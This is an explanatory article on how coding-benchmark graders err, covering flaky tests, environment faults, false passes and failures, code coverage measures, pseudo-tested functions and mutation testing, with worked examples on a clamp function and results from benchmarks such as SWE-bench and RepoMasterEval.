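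Even the memory allowance can affect pass rates. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than under strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model succeed with methods that would otherwise have run out of memory, such as installing large packages. On SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

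### Flaky tests and faulty environments

All of this assumes that the tests give the same result every time. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects 400 times, 200 in a fixed order and 200 in random order. They found that 7,571 of the tests (0.86%) were flaky and that 4.5% of the projects had at least one flaky test.

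Test order caused 59% of cases. One test may change a setting that another relies on, or create a database connection that a later test needs. Such tests can pass consistently in the developers' usual order but fail when a grader runs only some of them, as RepoCod and SWE-bench do. Problems with the machines, such as a package failing to install, caused another 28%. The remaining 13% mostly involved network connections or random numbers. One test shuffled a deck of cards and failed if the top card stayed the same. Another scheduled a job to run every five minutes and failed if the next run was less than a second away.

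Because a function has to pass every test, even a spurious failure rate below 1% per test can lead the grader to reject many correct functions. If each of the 314 tests for an average RepoCod function fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, a correct function passes them all with probability 0.999³¹⁴, or about 0.73. The grader rejects it the other 27% of the time.

That figure is an illustration, not a measurement of RepoCod. Many of the 314 tests are the same test run on different inputs, so they are likely to fail together. With 68 independent tests, one for each test function, the figure would be 6.6%. Flaky tests also cluster in a minority of projects, so most functions might never be affected while a few would fail often.

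Some faults produce the same wrong result every time. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 17 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from its evaluation. Nine had tests that needed the internet, which the evaluation blocked, so those tests timed out whatever the model wrote. Three had recorded test names that didn't match the log. Two had environments that could no longer load the tests, two had gold patches that failed their own tests, and one passed before anyone had changed the code.

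A home-made grader can do much worse. The one in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* originally rejected the gold patch in 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks. It ran everything with pytest, which doesn't work for Django or for SymPy, an algebra package. In seven tasks, pytest also gave tests different names from those on SWE-bench's list, so the grader couldn't find them.

Library versions are another cause. A fix may change which packages a project needs, and *MemDev-Bench* (2026) warns that a valid patch can fail if the grader's environment still follows the old requirements. Environments also become outdated over time. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most where outdated environments, wrong resource limits or misleading instructions had caused earlier failures.

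### Reruns and exclusion lists

The usual remedy is to rerun each failed test and count it as passed if it then succeeds. In the 314-test example, one rerun would reduce false rejections from 27% to about 0.03%. Gruber and colleagues found that most flaky tests pass far more often than they fail, so one to three reruns usually show whether a failure was spurious. But a rerun can hide a real fault. If a model's code works only half the time, one rerun raises its chance of acceptance from 50% to 75%.

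Finding flaky tests in advance is much harder because they pass so often. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a passing test isn't flaky. Benchmark builders do far fewer. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) required tasks to give consistent results in repeated runs, and *MemDev-Bench* uses three runs with the reference patch. A suite as unreliable as the one in the 314-test example would pass three runs in a row 39% of the time.

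Bad tests and tasks can go on an exclusion list once a grader finds them. Removing a single test keeps the task but may let through faults that only that test would have detected. Removing the whole task avoids this but makes the benchmark smaller. Either way, the list should be final before anyone compares models. *Arctic-SWE* uses the same 483 tasks throughout, so its scores are comparable with each other, though not exactly with scores on all 500. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks would be 66.8% on 500 if the missing tasks counted as failures.

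### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose a grader makes errors of both kinds. It rejects a share r of correct solutions, which are false failures, and accepts a share a of incorrect ones, which are false passes. If the true share of correct solutions is t, the observed pass rate is

observed rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly (t = 0.60), and the tests reject 10% of correct solutions (r = 0.10) and accept 20% of incorrect ones (a = 0.20), then 54 correct and 8 incorrect solutions pass. The observed pass rate is 62%, only 2 points above the true rate, because the 6 correct solutions that fail nearly offset the 8 incorrect ones that pass. Even so, about 13% of the passing solutions are wrong.

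How well the two errors cancel depends on how often the model is right. With the same r and a, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 34%, and almost half of its passing solutions are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 83%, and only 2% of its passing solutions are wrong. The measured gap between the models is 49 points instead of 70, because the formula multiplies every difference in t by 1 − r − a, here 0.7. A perfect model would score 90%, so models can appear to have stopped improving on a benchmark with many false failures.

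If r and a are known, a reader can solve for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

But the value of a may differ between models. If a second model is also right 60% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, giving a = 0.30, it scores 66% and appears 4 points better.

More attempts don't correct the error from weak tests. A weak test accepts the same incorrect code every time, so repeated runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong pass rate. Pass@k makes the error larger because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. If a model never solves a task, but the tests accept incorrect code in 2% of its attempts, the task will count as solved in 87% of batches of 100 attempts.

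Published audits rarely give r and a directly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit in which 68 of 877 passing patches (8%) failed a broader set of the developers' tests. Like the 13% in the example, this is a share of passes, whereas a is a share of incorrect solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, but this doesn't give r either, since a correct solution may still pass a broken task.

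## What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. It partly indicates how thorough the tests are and takes only one extra run to measure. Repeated runs don't reveal thoroughness.

### Lines, branches and functions

Written with `if` statements and with its lines numbered, `clamp` looks like this:

```
1  def clamp(x, lo, hi):
2      """Return x, limited to the range from lo to hi."""
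3      if x < lo:
4          x = lo
5      if x > hi:
6          x = hi
7      return x
```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. The docstring on line 2 doesn't count, so `clamp` has six executable lines. Branch coverage is the share of exits taken from lines where the program can continue in more than one place. Each `if` has two exits, one for true and one for false, so `clamp` has four. Function coverage is the share of functions that the tests enter at least once, however little of each function they run.

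| Tests run | Lines | Branch exits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the file is only imported | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 10% |
| `test_inside` | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 60% |
| `test_inside` and `test_below` | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 80% |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The last column follows the formula of coverage.py, the usual coverage tool for Python, which adds lines and branch exits together when it measures both. The three measures can differ a lot, as in a sample report in coverage.py's *FAQ and other help* that shows 8% of statements covered, 31% of branches and 11% in total. A paper that reports only "coverage" could be referring to any of the three.

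Full line coverage doesn't imply full branch coverage. In an example from coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*, a function sets `y = 10` if `x` is true and then returns `y`. One call with `x = 1` runs every line, but the condition is never false. A call with `x = 0` would take the untested branch and crash because `y` never gets a value.

Coverage.py works in three phases. While the tests run, Python calls it for each line that executes, and it saves the file name and line number. For branches it saves pairs of line numbers, so the pair (3, 5) means line 5 of `clamp` ran immediately after line 3. In the second phase, it works out what could have run. The executable lines come from a table in Python's compiled files, and the possible branches come from the grammatical structure of the source. The last phase produces a report that lists whatever could have run but didn't as missing coverage.

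Because coverage.py works with line numbers, it can't detect a decision that begins and ends on one line. The original body of `clamp`, `return max(lo, min(x, hi))`, reaches 100% line and branch coverage with `test_inside` alone, although that test never makes either limit take effect. `return lo if x < lo else hi if x > hi else x` also reaches 100% with that test, although it contains two decisions. According to Pynguin's *Coverage measurement*, the test generator looks for conditional jumps in bytecode, the simpler instructions that Python translates a program into, so it can count both decisions in the second version. Its branch figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of coverage.py.

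A coverage total of 100% may not include all the code, because coverage.py excludes some of it by default. It ignores lines that contain only `...`, a placeholder for an unwritten body, and any branch that a programmer has marked with the comment `# pragma: no branch`.

### The report for utils.py

The *RepoMasterEval* benchmark (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) removes pieces of code from repositories for a model to fill in. Coverage reports are used to find pieces that the existing tests run. The paper includes one such report for `utils.py`, a file in a project called Raven, where the tests executed 28 of 59 statements, or 47%.

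Some of those 28 lines run without any test. Python executes a `def` line when it imports the file, which creates the function, but the body runs only when something calls the function. Coverage.py's FAQ warns that a file can therefore have a moderate coverage total before anyone has written a test for it.

In the `utils.py` report, all 31 unexecuted lines fall into five groups, each of which comes right after an executed line:

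| Executed line | Unexecuted lines after it |
|---|---|
| 26 | 27 |
| 30 | 37 to 39, 41 to 43 |
| 46 | 20 lines between 52 and 84 |
| 107 | 116, 117, 119 |
| 122 | 123 |

The missing lines would fit five functions that no test calls, and the gaps, such as the one between lines 30 and 37, would fit docstrings. Wu and colleagues print only the first 16 lines of the file, so this explanation is inferred, but it accounts for every missing line.

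Those first 16 lines contain nine executed imports and, on line 14, the `def` line of a function called `get_dependencies_in_code`. With the five lines in the table, that makes 15 statements that would run on import alone, giving 25% coverage without any tests. Only 13 of the other 44 statements (30%) ran, and some of those are probably `def` lines too.

Wu and colleagues chose `get_dependencies_in_code` as a piece of code to remove. The tests ran both lines of its body, 15 and 16, which supports that choice. Line 14, the `def` line, would have counted as executed even if no test had called the function. No test ran the body of the function that seems to start on line 46, so if they had removed that one, a model could have written anything that Python can parse and every test would still have passed.

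### The repository, the target function and the model's answer

The 47% coverage for `utils.py` describes neither function well, because the tests ran all of one and none of the other. Coverage for a whole repository is even less informative about a single task. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, counted an average of 11,769 tests in the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, of which only about 528 run the functions to be repaired. The other 95% can raise the repository's coverage without affecting the grade.

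A benchmark should report coverage of the target function, preferably excluding its `def` line. Recent versions of coverage.py can report coverage by function and class. The tool can also record which tests ran each line, but not yet with its fastest measurement method, which is the default from Python 3.14 on.

Even that figure usually describes the reference solution, because a benchmark's builders measure coverage before any model has answered. The model's code may have branches that the original lacked. Suppose a model adds a shortcut for colour values to `clamp`:

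```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    """Return x, limited to the range from lo to hi."""
    if lo == 0 and hi == 255:
        return x % 256
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

The shortcut turns 300 into 44, the remainder after division by 256, instead of 255. The three tests all use the range 0 to 10, so they never run the shortcut, and the code passes. The benchmark could truthfully report 100% coverage of the reference solution even though the tests ran only two of the three lines in this function body.

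Coverage of a model's answer is easy to measure because the grader already runs the tests on it. This coverage varies between models and attempts, so it isn't a fixed property of the benchmark, but it shows which parts of a particular answer the tests never executed.

### What execution can and cannot show

If the tests never run a line, a fault in that line will not change the result as long as the file still loads. When tests cover only 60% of a function's lines, a pass is therefore no evidence about the other 40%.

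High coverage does not guarantee that the tests will catch a bug. If line 4 in the numbered version of `clamp` is changed from `x = lo` to `x = 0`, the three tests still execute all six lines and take all four exits. They all pass because 0 is the only lower limit they use, but `clamp(3, 5, 10)` now returns 0 instead of 5. The coverage report still shows 100%, so it does not show that a test is missing.

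A stricter measure would not have helped the benchmark's builders here. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) call path coverage, which counts every route through the code, the best measure in principle. They rejected it because the number of routes grows exponentially, so ten `if` statements in a row can produce 1,024. But the three tests already take every route through the correct `clamp` that is possible when `lo` is not larger than `hi`, and they lack only a different input on one of those routes.

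Coverage also can't reveal code that the model omitted, because missing code has no lines to count as unexecuted. For example, the faulty body `return max(x, lo)` ignores the upper limit, but `test_below` and `test_inside` still cover it completely.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a fault of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another process. That process accepts only text, so the gold patch first converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Patches from 25 of the entries they examined omit the conversion and still pass. The test runs the relevant line in all of these patches, but a numeric password would make them crash.

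Mündler and colleagues found that, across SWE-bench as a whole, the tests that existed before a fix already executed about 70% of the lines that needed changing. Almost none of those tests failed because of the reported problem. This is partly a result of how the benchmark was built. A bug that an existing test caught would probably never have reached the users who report issues, and some issues ask for features that nobody had written yet. The results show that faults can survive in code that tests execute, but not how often they do.

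### Functions that run unchecked

In the worst case, the tests run a function but check nothing that depends on it. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, call such functions pseudo-tested. They give the example of a Java class that stores a number, starting at 0. One method (a function that belongs to the class) adds to the number, and another checks whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. This test covers every method, line and branch, but it would still pass if the adding method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

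To find such methods, Niedermayr and colleagues removed the body of one method at a time and ran every test that reached it. If the method returned a value, they tried two constants in its place, such as 0 and 1 for an integer. They counted a method as pseudo-tested if no test failed after any of these changes. They left out methods too trivial to be worth testing, such as those that only read or set one value.

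They applied this to 14 open-source Java projects. In the six with unit tests, an average of 11% of the methods that the tests reached were pseudo-tested. In the eight where they used system tests, which run a large part of a program and compare the end result, the average was 35%. The projects varied widely:

| Project | Kind of tests | Methods the tests reach | Pseudo-tested share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
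| Apache Commons Lang | Unit | 93.0% | 1.9% |
| Apache Commons Math | Unit | 84.8% | 10.6% |
| Apache Commons Net | Unit | 29.0% | 18.4% |
| Predictor | System | 72.4% | 52.7% |
| LittleProxy | System | 45.4% | 71.4% |

In 11 of the 14 projects, more than half of the pseudo-tested methods were of medium or high importance. This classification is rough, because it was based on the methods' names and nobody read all the code. Some pseudo-tested methods don't matter, such as those that write log messages or produce random numbers, and random output is hard to test.

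Niedermayr and colleagues conclude that coverage is a usable guide for unit tests but a poor one for system tests. Their conclusion about unit tests is generous, because the bar for avoiding the label "pseudo-tested" is very low: only one test has to fail when all of a method's logic is removed. A function can clear that bar and still be wrong, like the version of `clamp` that returns 0 instead of `lo`.

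When a benchmark's target function is pseudo-tested, any answer that returns a value of the right type is likely to pass. Suppose 11% of a benchmark's targets were pseudo-tested and its tests were otherwise perfect. A model that solves 30% of the tasks would score about 38%, provided its wrong answers don't crash. If the share of pseudo-tested targets matched the rate for system tests, the model would score about 55%. These examples use rates from Java projects and are not estimates for a Python benchmark. They suggest that tests which reach a function through a long chain of calls should be trusted less than tests which call it directly.

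Checking that tests fail without a working function body doesn't catch every weak test. If `clamp` had only the earlier `test_brightness`, which accepts any result of at least 0, the test would still fail under RepoCod's `assert False`. It would also fail if the grader deleted the body, because `clamp` would then return `None`, and comparing `None` with 0 raises an exception. Only a plausible constant would expose the problem, because the test passes when the whole body is `return 0` or `return 1`. Trying both constants takes two extra runs per function, which is little work for a benchmark that people will use for years.

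Issue fixes have some built-in protection, because the result of a fail-to-pass test must depend on some part of the change. But a gold patch may alter several functions, and one such test can't show that the result depends on all of them.

### Coverage of classes and of changed lines

Published coverage figures differ greatly between artificial and real code. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) used Pynguin to generate tests for two sets of Python classes. The tests covered an average of 93.2% of branches in ClassEval, 100 classes that researchers wrote by hand for testing models, and 58.7% in RealClassEval, 400 classes from open-source projects. Pynguin ran with the same settings and a three-minute limit per class on both sets. The difference therefore reflects how hard the code is to test automatically, not how carefully the projects' own developers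 tested it.

Tests for a typical RealClassEval class don't run more than 40% of its branches, so they can't detect faults there. Running the other branches doesn't guarantee that the tests check the results. Rahman and colleagues examined the tests of 78 classes and found that 69 had at least one explicit assertion. The other nine relied entirely on calls that were supposed to raise an exception. An assertion may also check only a value's type, and they did not measure how many faults the tests would detect.

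Models pass 84 to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but only 25 to 34% on RealClassEval. Uneven coverage does not seem to explain the gap. When Rahman and colleagues added coverage to their statistical model, the estimated effect of moving from artificial to real classes shrank by at most about 4%.

For issue fixes, the most relevant figure is coverage of the changed lines. Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, a benchmark in which models write tests for issues, define it over the lines that the gold patch deletes and adds:

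coverage of changed lines = (deleted lines run in the old code + added lines run in the new code) / (all deleted lines + all added lines)

In the `clamp` repair, the developer deletes `return max(x, lo)` and adds `return max(lo, min(x, hi))`. The new test, `test_above`, runs the deleted line in the old version and the added line in the new one, so it covers both changed lines.

Model-written tests that failed before the fix and passed after it covered more than 90% of the changed lines, about the same as tests written by people. Other model-written tests covered less than 60%. This is roughly what one would expect, since a change can affect a test's result only if the test runs the changed code. The few percent of changed lines that the first group missed could still matter if, for instance, they handle a rare error.

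Mündler and colleagues use a slightly different definition, which *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) adopts for other programming languages. They count only executable changed lines, meaning those that the project's original tests or the developers' new tests run. This excludes comments and configuration files. It also excludes real code that no test reaches, so the original and new tests together always cover 100% of the remaining lines. The measure works for comparing a model's tests with the developers' tests, but not for finding gaps in the benchmark.

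The term "change coverage" has no fixed meaning. Mündler and colleagues count a changed line if the new tests make it run more often than before. *DPIAgent* (2026), which presents a system for writing such tests, describes the measure as limited to lines that no existing test covers. For the `clamp` repair, `test_above` gets a full score under the first definition but has no line to cover under the second, because `test_below` and `test_inside` already run both the old line and the new one. *DPIAgent* also reports a figure that counts coverage only when the tests reproduce the issue.

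All these figures describe the gold patch. A model that fixes the fault elsewhere or adds its own special case may change lines that the tests run less thoroughly or not at all.

### How much coverage to require

Benchmark builders have set very different minimums for coverage. RepoExec requires tests to cover at least 40% of a function's lines, while Xie and colleagues require full branch coverage in their evaluation set. Ahmed and colleagues started from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and required only that the developers' new tests run at least one line of the gold patch and go from failing to passing. Human reviewers had already screened all 500 tasks, but 44 still did not qualify.

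The effect of a minimum coverage threshold depends on what it counts. If it counts the `def` line, the version of `clamp` with a one-line body has two executable lines, and importing the file runs one of them. The function would then have 50% coverage and pass a 40% threshold without being called. A threshold for branches in the function body avoids this, except for code that makes its decisions within one line.

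A high coverage minimum also changes which code gets into the benchmark. Real functions contain error handling and connections to outside systems that are hard to exercise in a test, which is probably why Pynguin did so much worse on real classes. A strict threshold would keep most of ClassEval and remove much of RealClassEval, leaving a benchmark with better tests but less realistic tasks. Builders can keep the functions that fall below the threshold by writing more tests for them, though this takes time.

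Those extra tests need to call the code and also check its results. *TestGenEval* (Jain, Roziere and Synnaeve) points out that coverage is easy to game, because a test can call the code and then assert `True`. The risk is greatest when a language model is told to write tests that raise the coverage percentage.

The gain from filling coverage gaps can also be small. Yu and colleagues had a model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at lines that had not yet run raised the number only to 198. Adding tests designed to expose plausible but wrong patches then raised it to 251. The first batch may already have reached most of the code, leaving little for the second to add. But most of the later improvement came from better checks on code that the tests could already reach.

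A sensible minimum would be for the tests to cover the branches of the target function's body and to fail when a constant replaces that body. When a model's answer passes, the grader can measure coverage again on the model's own code. Any line that did not run is ungraded, and someone who plans to use the code should read that line or write a test for it.

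## Whether coverage predicts the detection of faults

Replacing a function's body with a constant creates a crude fault, and tests that catch it may still miss a smaller one. Mutation testing introduces many small faults, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. Researchers have used it to check whether tests catch more faults in better-covered code, and they disagree.

### Mutants of clamp

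A mutant is a copy of correct code with one small deliberate fault. A mutation tool creates it by applying a rule, called an operator, at one place in the code. Wu and colleagues, who built RepoMasterEval, used 14 operators for Python. Some swap one symbol for another, such as `+` for `-`, `<` for `>` or `and` for `or`. Others change a constant, negate a condition, or delete a statement or an exception handler.

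The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tests on the original code and confirm that they pass.
2. Apply one operator at one place to create a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, it has survived.
4. Repeat for the other operators and places, then divide the number of killed mutants by the total. The result is the mutation score.

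Here are six mutants of the version of `clamp` with numbered lines, and what its three tests do to them:

| Line | Original | Mutant | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `x < lo` | `x > lo` | All three |
| 3 | `x < lo` | `x <= lo` | None |
| 4 | `x = lo` | `pass` | `test_below` |
| 5 | `x > hi` | `not x > hi` | All three |
| 5 | `x > hi` | `x >= hi` | None |
| 6 | `x = hi` | `pass` | `test_above` |

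The tests kill four of the six mutants, a score of 67%. Both survivors are equivalent mutants, which behave just like the original. In the first, setting `x` to `lo` when `x` already equals `lo` changes nothing, so no test could kill it. Excluding the equivalent mutants raises the score to 100%. The equivalence is easy to see in a function this short, but no program can decide it for code in general, so someone has to inspect the survivors or accept a score that is somewhat too low.

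Even a score of 100% doesn't mean that the tests would catch every fault. The earlier faulty version with `x = 0` on line 4 passes all three tests, although it isn't equivalent to the original. None of the 14 operators would create it, because none of them replaces a variable with a constant.

The mutation score can also be raw or normalised. The raw score counts every mutant, so it partly measures coverage, because tests can't kill a mutant on a line they never run. The normalised score counts only mutants on lines that the tests ran. If the equivalent mutants are left out, `test_inside` alone gives `clamp` a raw score of 2 out of 4 and a normalised score of 2 out of 2.

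A test can kill a mutant just because the mutant crashes. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) identifies these kills by running each test again without its assertions. If a mutant survives only the second run, its kill in the first run depended on an assertion. All four kills in the `clamp` example depend on assertions, whereas a misspelled variable name would crash the test with or without them.

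### The argument about suite size

The best-known sceptical result comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built test suites of chosen sizes by drawing tests at random from the suites of large Java projects, then measured the correlation between the suites' coverage and their mutation scores. A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together exactly.

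When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the suites, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was moderate to high. Among suites with the same number of tests, it was usually low to moderate. The number of tests was itself a good predictor of the mutation score. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommend coverage for finding code that needs more tests, but not as a target.

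Their study used mutants in place of real faults, and a later result cast doubt on that substitution too. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reports that the correlation between the two also largely disappeared once suite size was fixed.

Other studies are more favourable. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, including Inozemtseva and Holmes, found that suites good at killing mutants tend to be good at finding real faults, even when coverage is taken into account. The 2014 study did not control for suite size, however, so it doesn't answer Papadakis and colleagues.

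*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) questions comparing several suites for one program, because developers seldom have to choose between suites. They have one suite and want to know how good it is. Across a large set of open-source projects, each with its own suite, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants the tests would kill, ahead of branch and path coverage.

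Whether to control for suite size depends on how size affects coverage and mutation scores. If large suites score higher on both merely because they are large, comparing suites of equal size removes a distortion. But developers raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests fixed also removes much of the variation in coverage that the study is meant to examine. In *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including both Holmes and Just, reviewed the contradictory analyses and argued that size is not a confounding variable (an outside factor that distorts the comparison).

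Comparing suites of equal size is right for someone who is limited to ten tests and has to choose which ten. A benchmark builder usually has one suite for each function and wants to know whether it would catch a wrong answer, so the correlation without a control for size is closer to their situation. The number of tests would also be an awkward substitute for coverage, because it depends on whether each input counts as a separate test.

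### Tests written by language models

Zhao and colleagues repeated both sceptical studies with tests written by language models. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 open-source projects that includes the buggy and fixed versions of the code. For every method, at least one of the developers' tests failed on the buggy version.

Eleven models wrote tests for both versions of each method. Two of them did so both with and without extended reasoning, making 13 set-ups, which produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method's code and some surrounding code. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

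The main comparison gives each set-up one average for coverage, one for mutation score and one for the share of bugs detected. These are the correlations with bug detection when the models had seen the correct code:

| Measure | All tests | 3 tests per method | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21* | 0.53* | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
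| Modified condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.10* | 0.55* | 0.59 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.49* | 0.35* | 0.39* | 0.53* |

An asterisk marks values that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Modified condition coverage is a stricter measure based on the separate parts of a compound condition.

Models whose tests covered more branches also found more bugs, even when every suite had the same number of tests. Branch coverage predicted bug detection as well as the raw mutation score did, and it takes much less computing to measure. When Zhao and colleagues pooled all the models' suites, the number of tests had almost no correlation with the raw mutation score (0.03).

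They suggest that their results differ from those of the earlier studies because the suites were created differently. Each of their suites was written for one method, so a long suite usually means the method has a lot to test. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests from a pool for the whole project, where each extra test automatically covered something new.

These results rest on only 13 points, some of which come from the same model. Even if all 13 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.86 would run from about 0.59 to 0.96. That correlation also depends on giving each method equal weight. When Zhao and colleagues instead added up the branches of all methods, so that long methods counted for more, the correlation fell to 0.54 and was no longer significant.

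Within a single model, coverage only weakly predicted bug detection. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 methods at random, averaged their coverage and bug detection, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlations between the two averages were typically below 0.2. Averaging over random draws leaves the correlation about the same as for individual methods, so a method with higher coverage was barely more likely to have its bug caught. Some of the weakness is due to noise, because each method has only one bug, which its tests either catch or miss. Still, coverage seems more useful for comparing two ways of writing tests for a whole benchmark than for deciding which functions have trustworthy tests.

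When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, the correlations were weak in every comparison. A model given faulty code may write tests that treat the fault as the intended behaviour. In one example, a Java method should compare the contents of two pieces of text, but its buggy version returns false if they are stored as different types. The test that a model wrote from the correct version asserts that "abc" in one type equals "abc" in the other, while the test it wrote from the buggy version asserts that they are not equal. Both tests run the code, but only the first could expose the bug.

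Mutation testing can't help in this setting because it starts from tests that pass on the existing code. A test that exposes the bug fails on that code, so the procedure would discard it.

Coverage is more informative when a benchmark generates tests from its reference solutions, provided that those solutions are correct. When an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) writes tests for its own answer, high coverage of that answer is little evidence that it is right.

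### When almost every suite has full coverage

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, September 2026) found almost no relationship between coverage and fault detection, measured by mutation score. Ten model set-ups, each used with four prompts, wrote tests for the 100 classes of ClassEval, producing 4,000 suites. Among the suites that ran successfully, mutation score had a correlation of 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage.

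But almost all of these suites had nearly full coverage, and the median was 100% for each of the 40 combinations of model and prompt. Coverage varied too little to predict much about which suites detect more faults.

The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose the correlation is r across suites with a wide range of coverage, and u is the spread of coverage in a narrower group as a fraction of the spread in the wide one. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrower group is

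r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.1, r′ is about 0.10, so a strong relationship would look like the one in the Python study if the spread of coverage shrank to a tenth. A value of 0.11 therefore can't rule out a strong relationship for Python classes, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

The model-written tests in *TestGenEval*, which uses the much larger files of SWE-bench's repositories, are at the other extreme. Jain and colleagues report average coverage from 1.2% to 35.2% for ten models, and mutation scores from 0.5% to 18.8%. The correlation between coverage and mutation score works out at 0.99 across the models. Much of this correlation is automatic, because tests that run only 1.2% of a file can't kill the mutants in the rest.

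Low coverage is therefore a clear warning that a test suite may miss faults, but differences between 95% and 100% are of little use in predicting how many it will detect. Many benchmark functions are in this upper range because the benchmark builders picked functions that the tests already covered.

The same Python study gives another reason not to judge a suite by its number of tests. Suites with more tests had slightly lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), possibly because complicated classes get more tests and are also harder to check.

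### RepoMasterEval before and after

Wu and colleagues improved one set of tests and measured what changed, whereas correlations compare different suites. They ran mutation testing on the code they had removed from RepoMasterEval's repositories, and wrote new tests for the mutants that survived, partly by hand and partly with a GPT model. Then they graded six models with the old and the new tests on 115 Python and 173 TypeScript tasks.

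| | Python before | Python after | TypeScript before | TypeScript after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 71% | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Mutation score | 73.6% | 84.5% | 58% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base | 43.5% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 34.8% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| CodeQwen | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder 2 | 20.9% | 16.5% | 19.1% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 22.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
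| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Coverage hardly changed, which is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had removed only code that the existing tests already ran. The new tests mostly checked the same lines more closely, so someone looking only at coverage would have thought the benchmark was unchanged.

The drops in the Python pass rates look small, at two to five answers per model out of 115 tasks, but they were uneven. StarCoder 2 lost 5 of its 24 passes, while DeepSeek-Coder-Base lost only 3 of 50. In TypeScript, DeepSeek-Coder-Base lost 12 of 65, and its lead over CodeQwen shrank from 7.5 points to 3.4. The order of the models stayed the same in both languages.

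A new test can demand something that the task left open, so someone would have to inspect the rejected answers to know how many were wrong. Wu and colleagues meant to add tests until no mutant survived, but the final Python mutation score was 84.5%. Equivalent mutants may account for some of the surviving mutants.

The models in this experiment are old, and the two GPT models did badly mainly because they failed to fill the gap as asked. GPT-4, for example, often repeated the code before the gap. The effect on current models could be larger or smaller, because they make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

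### What a dummy program passes

Another way to measure test strength, which takes less work, is to grade a program that does nothing useful. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ask models to rebuild 200 whole programs, such as the database SQLite, from their compiled versions and documentation. An agent writes the tests by running the original program and recording what it does. Yang and colleagues then measure the dummy pass rate, the share of those tests that a trivially incorrect program passes.

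Without any quality control, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average. Some tests checked only that the program exited without an error. Yang and colleagues then added a checker that flags weak assertions, including those that look for very short text or accept any of several results, and told the agent to revise them. The dummy's average pass rate fell to 3.7%, and they deleted the remaining tests it could pass.

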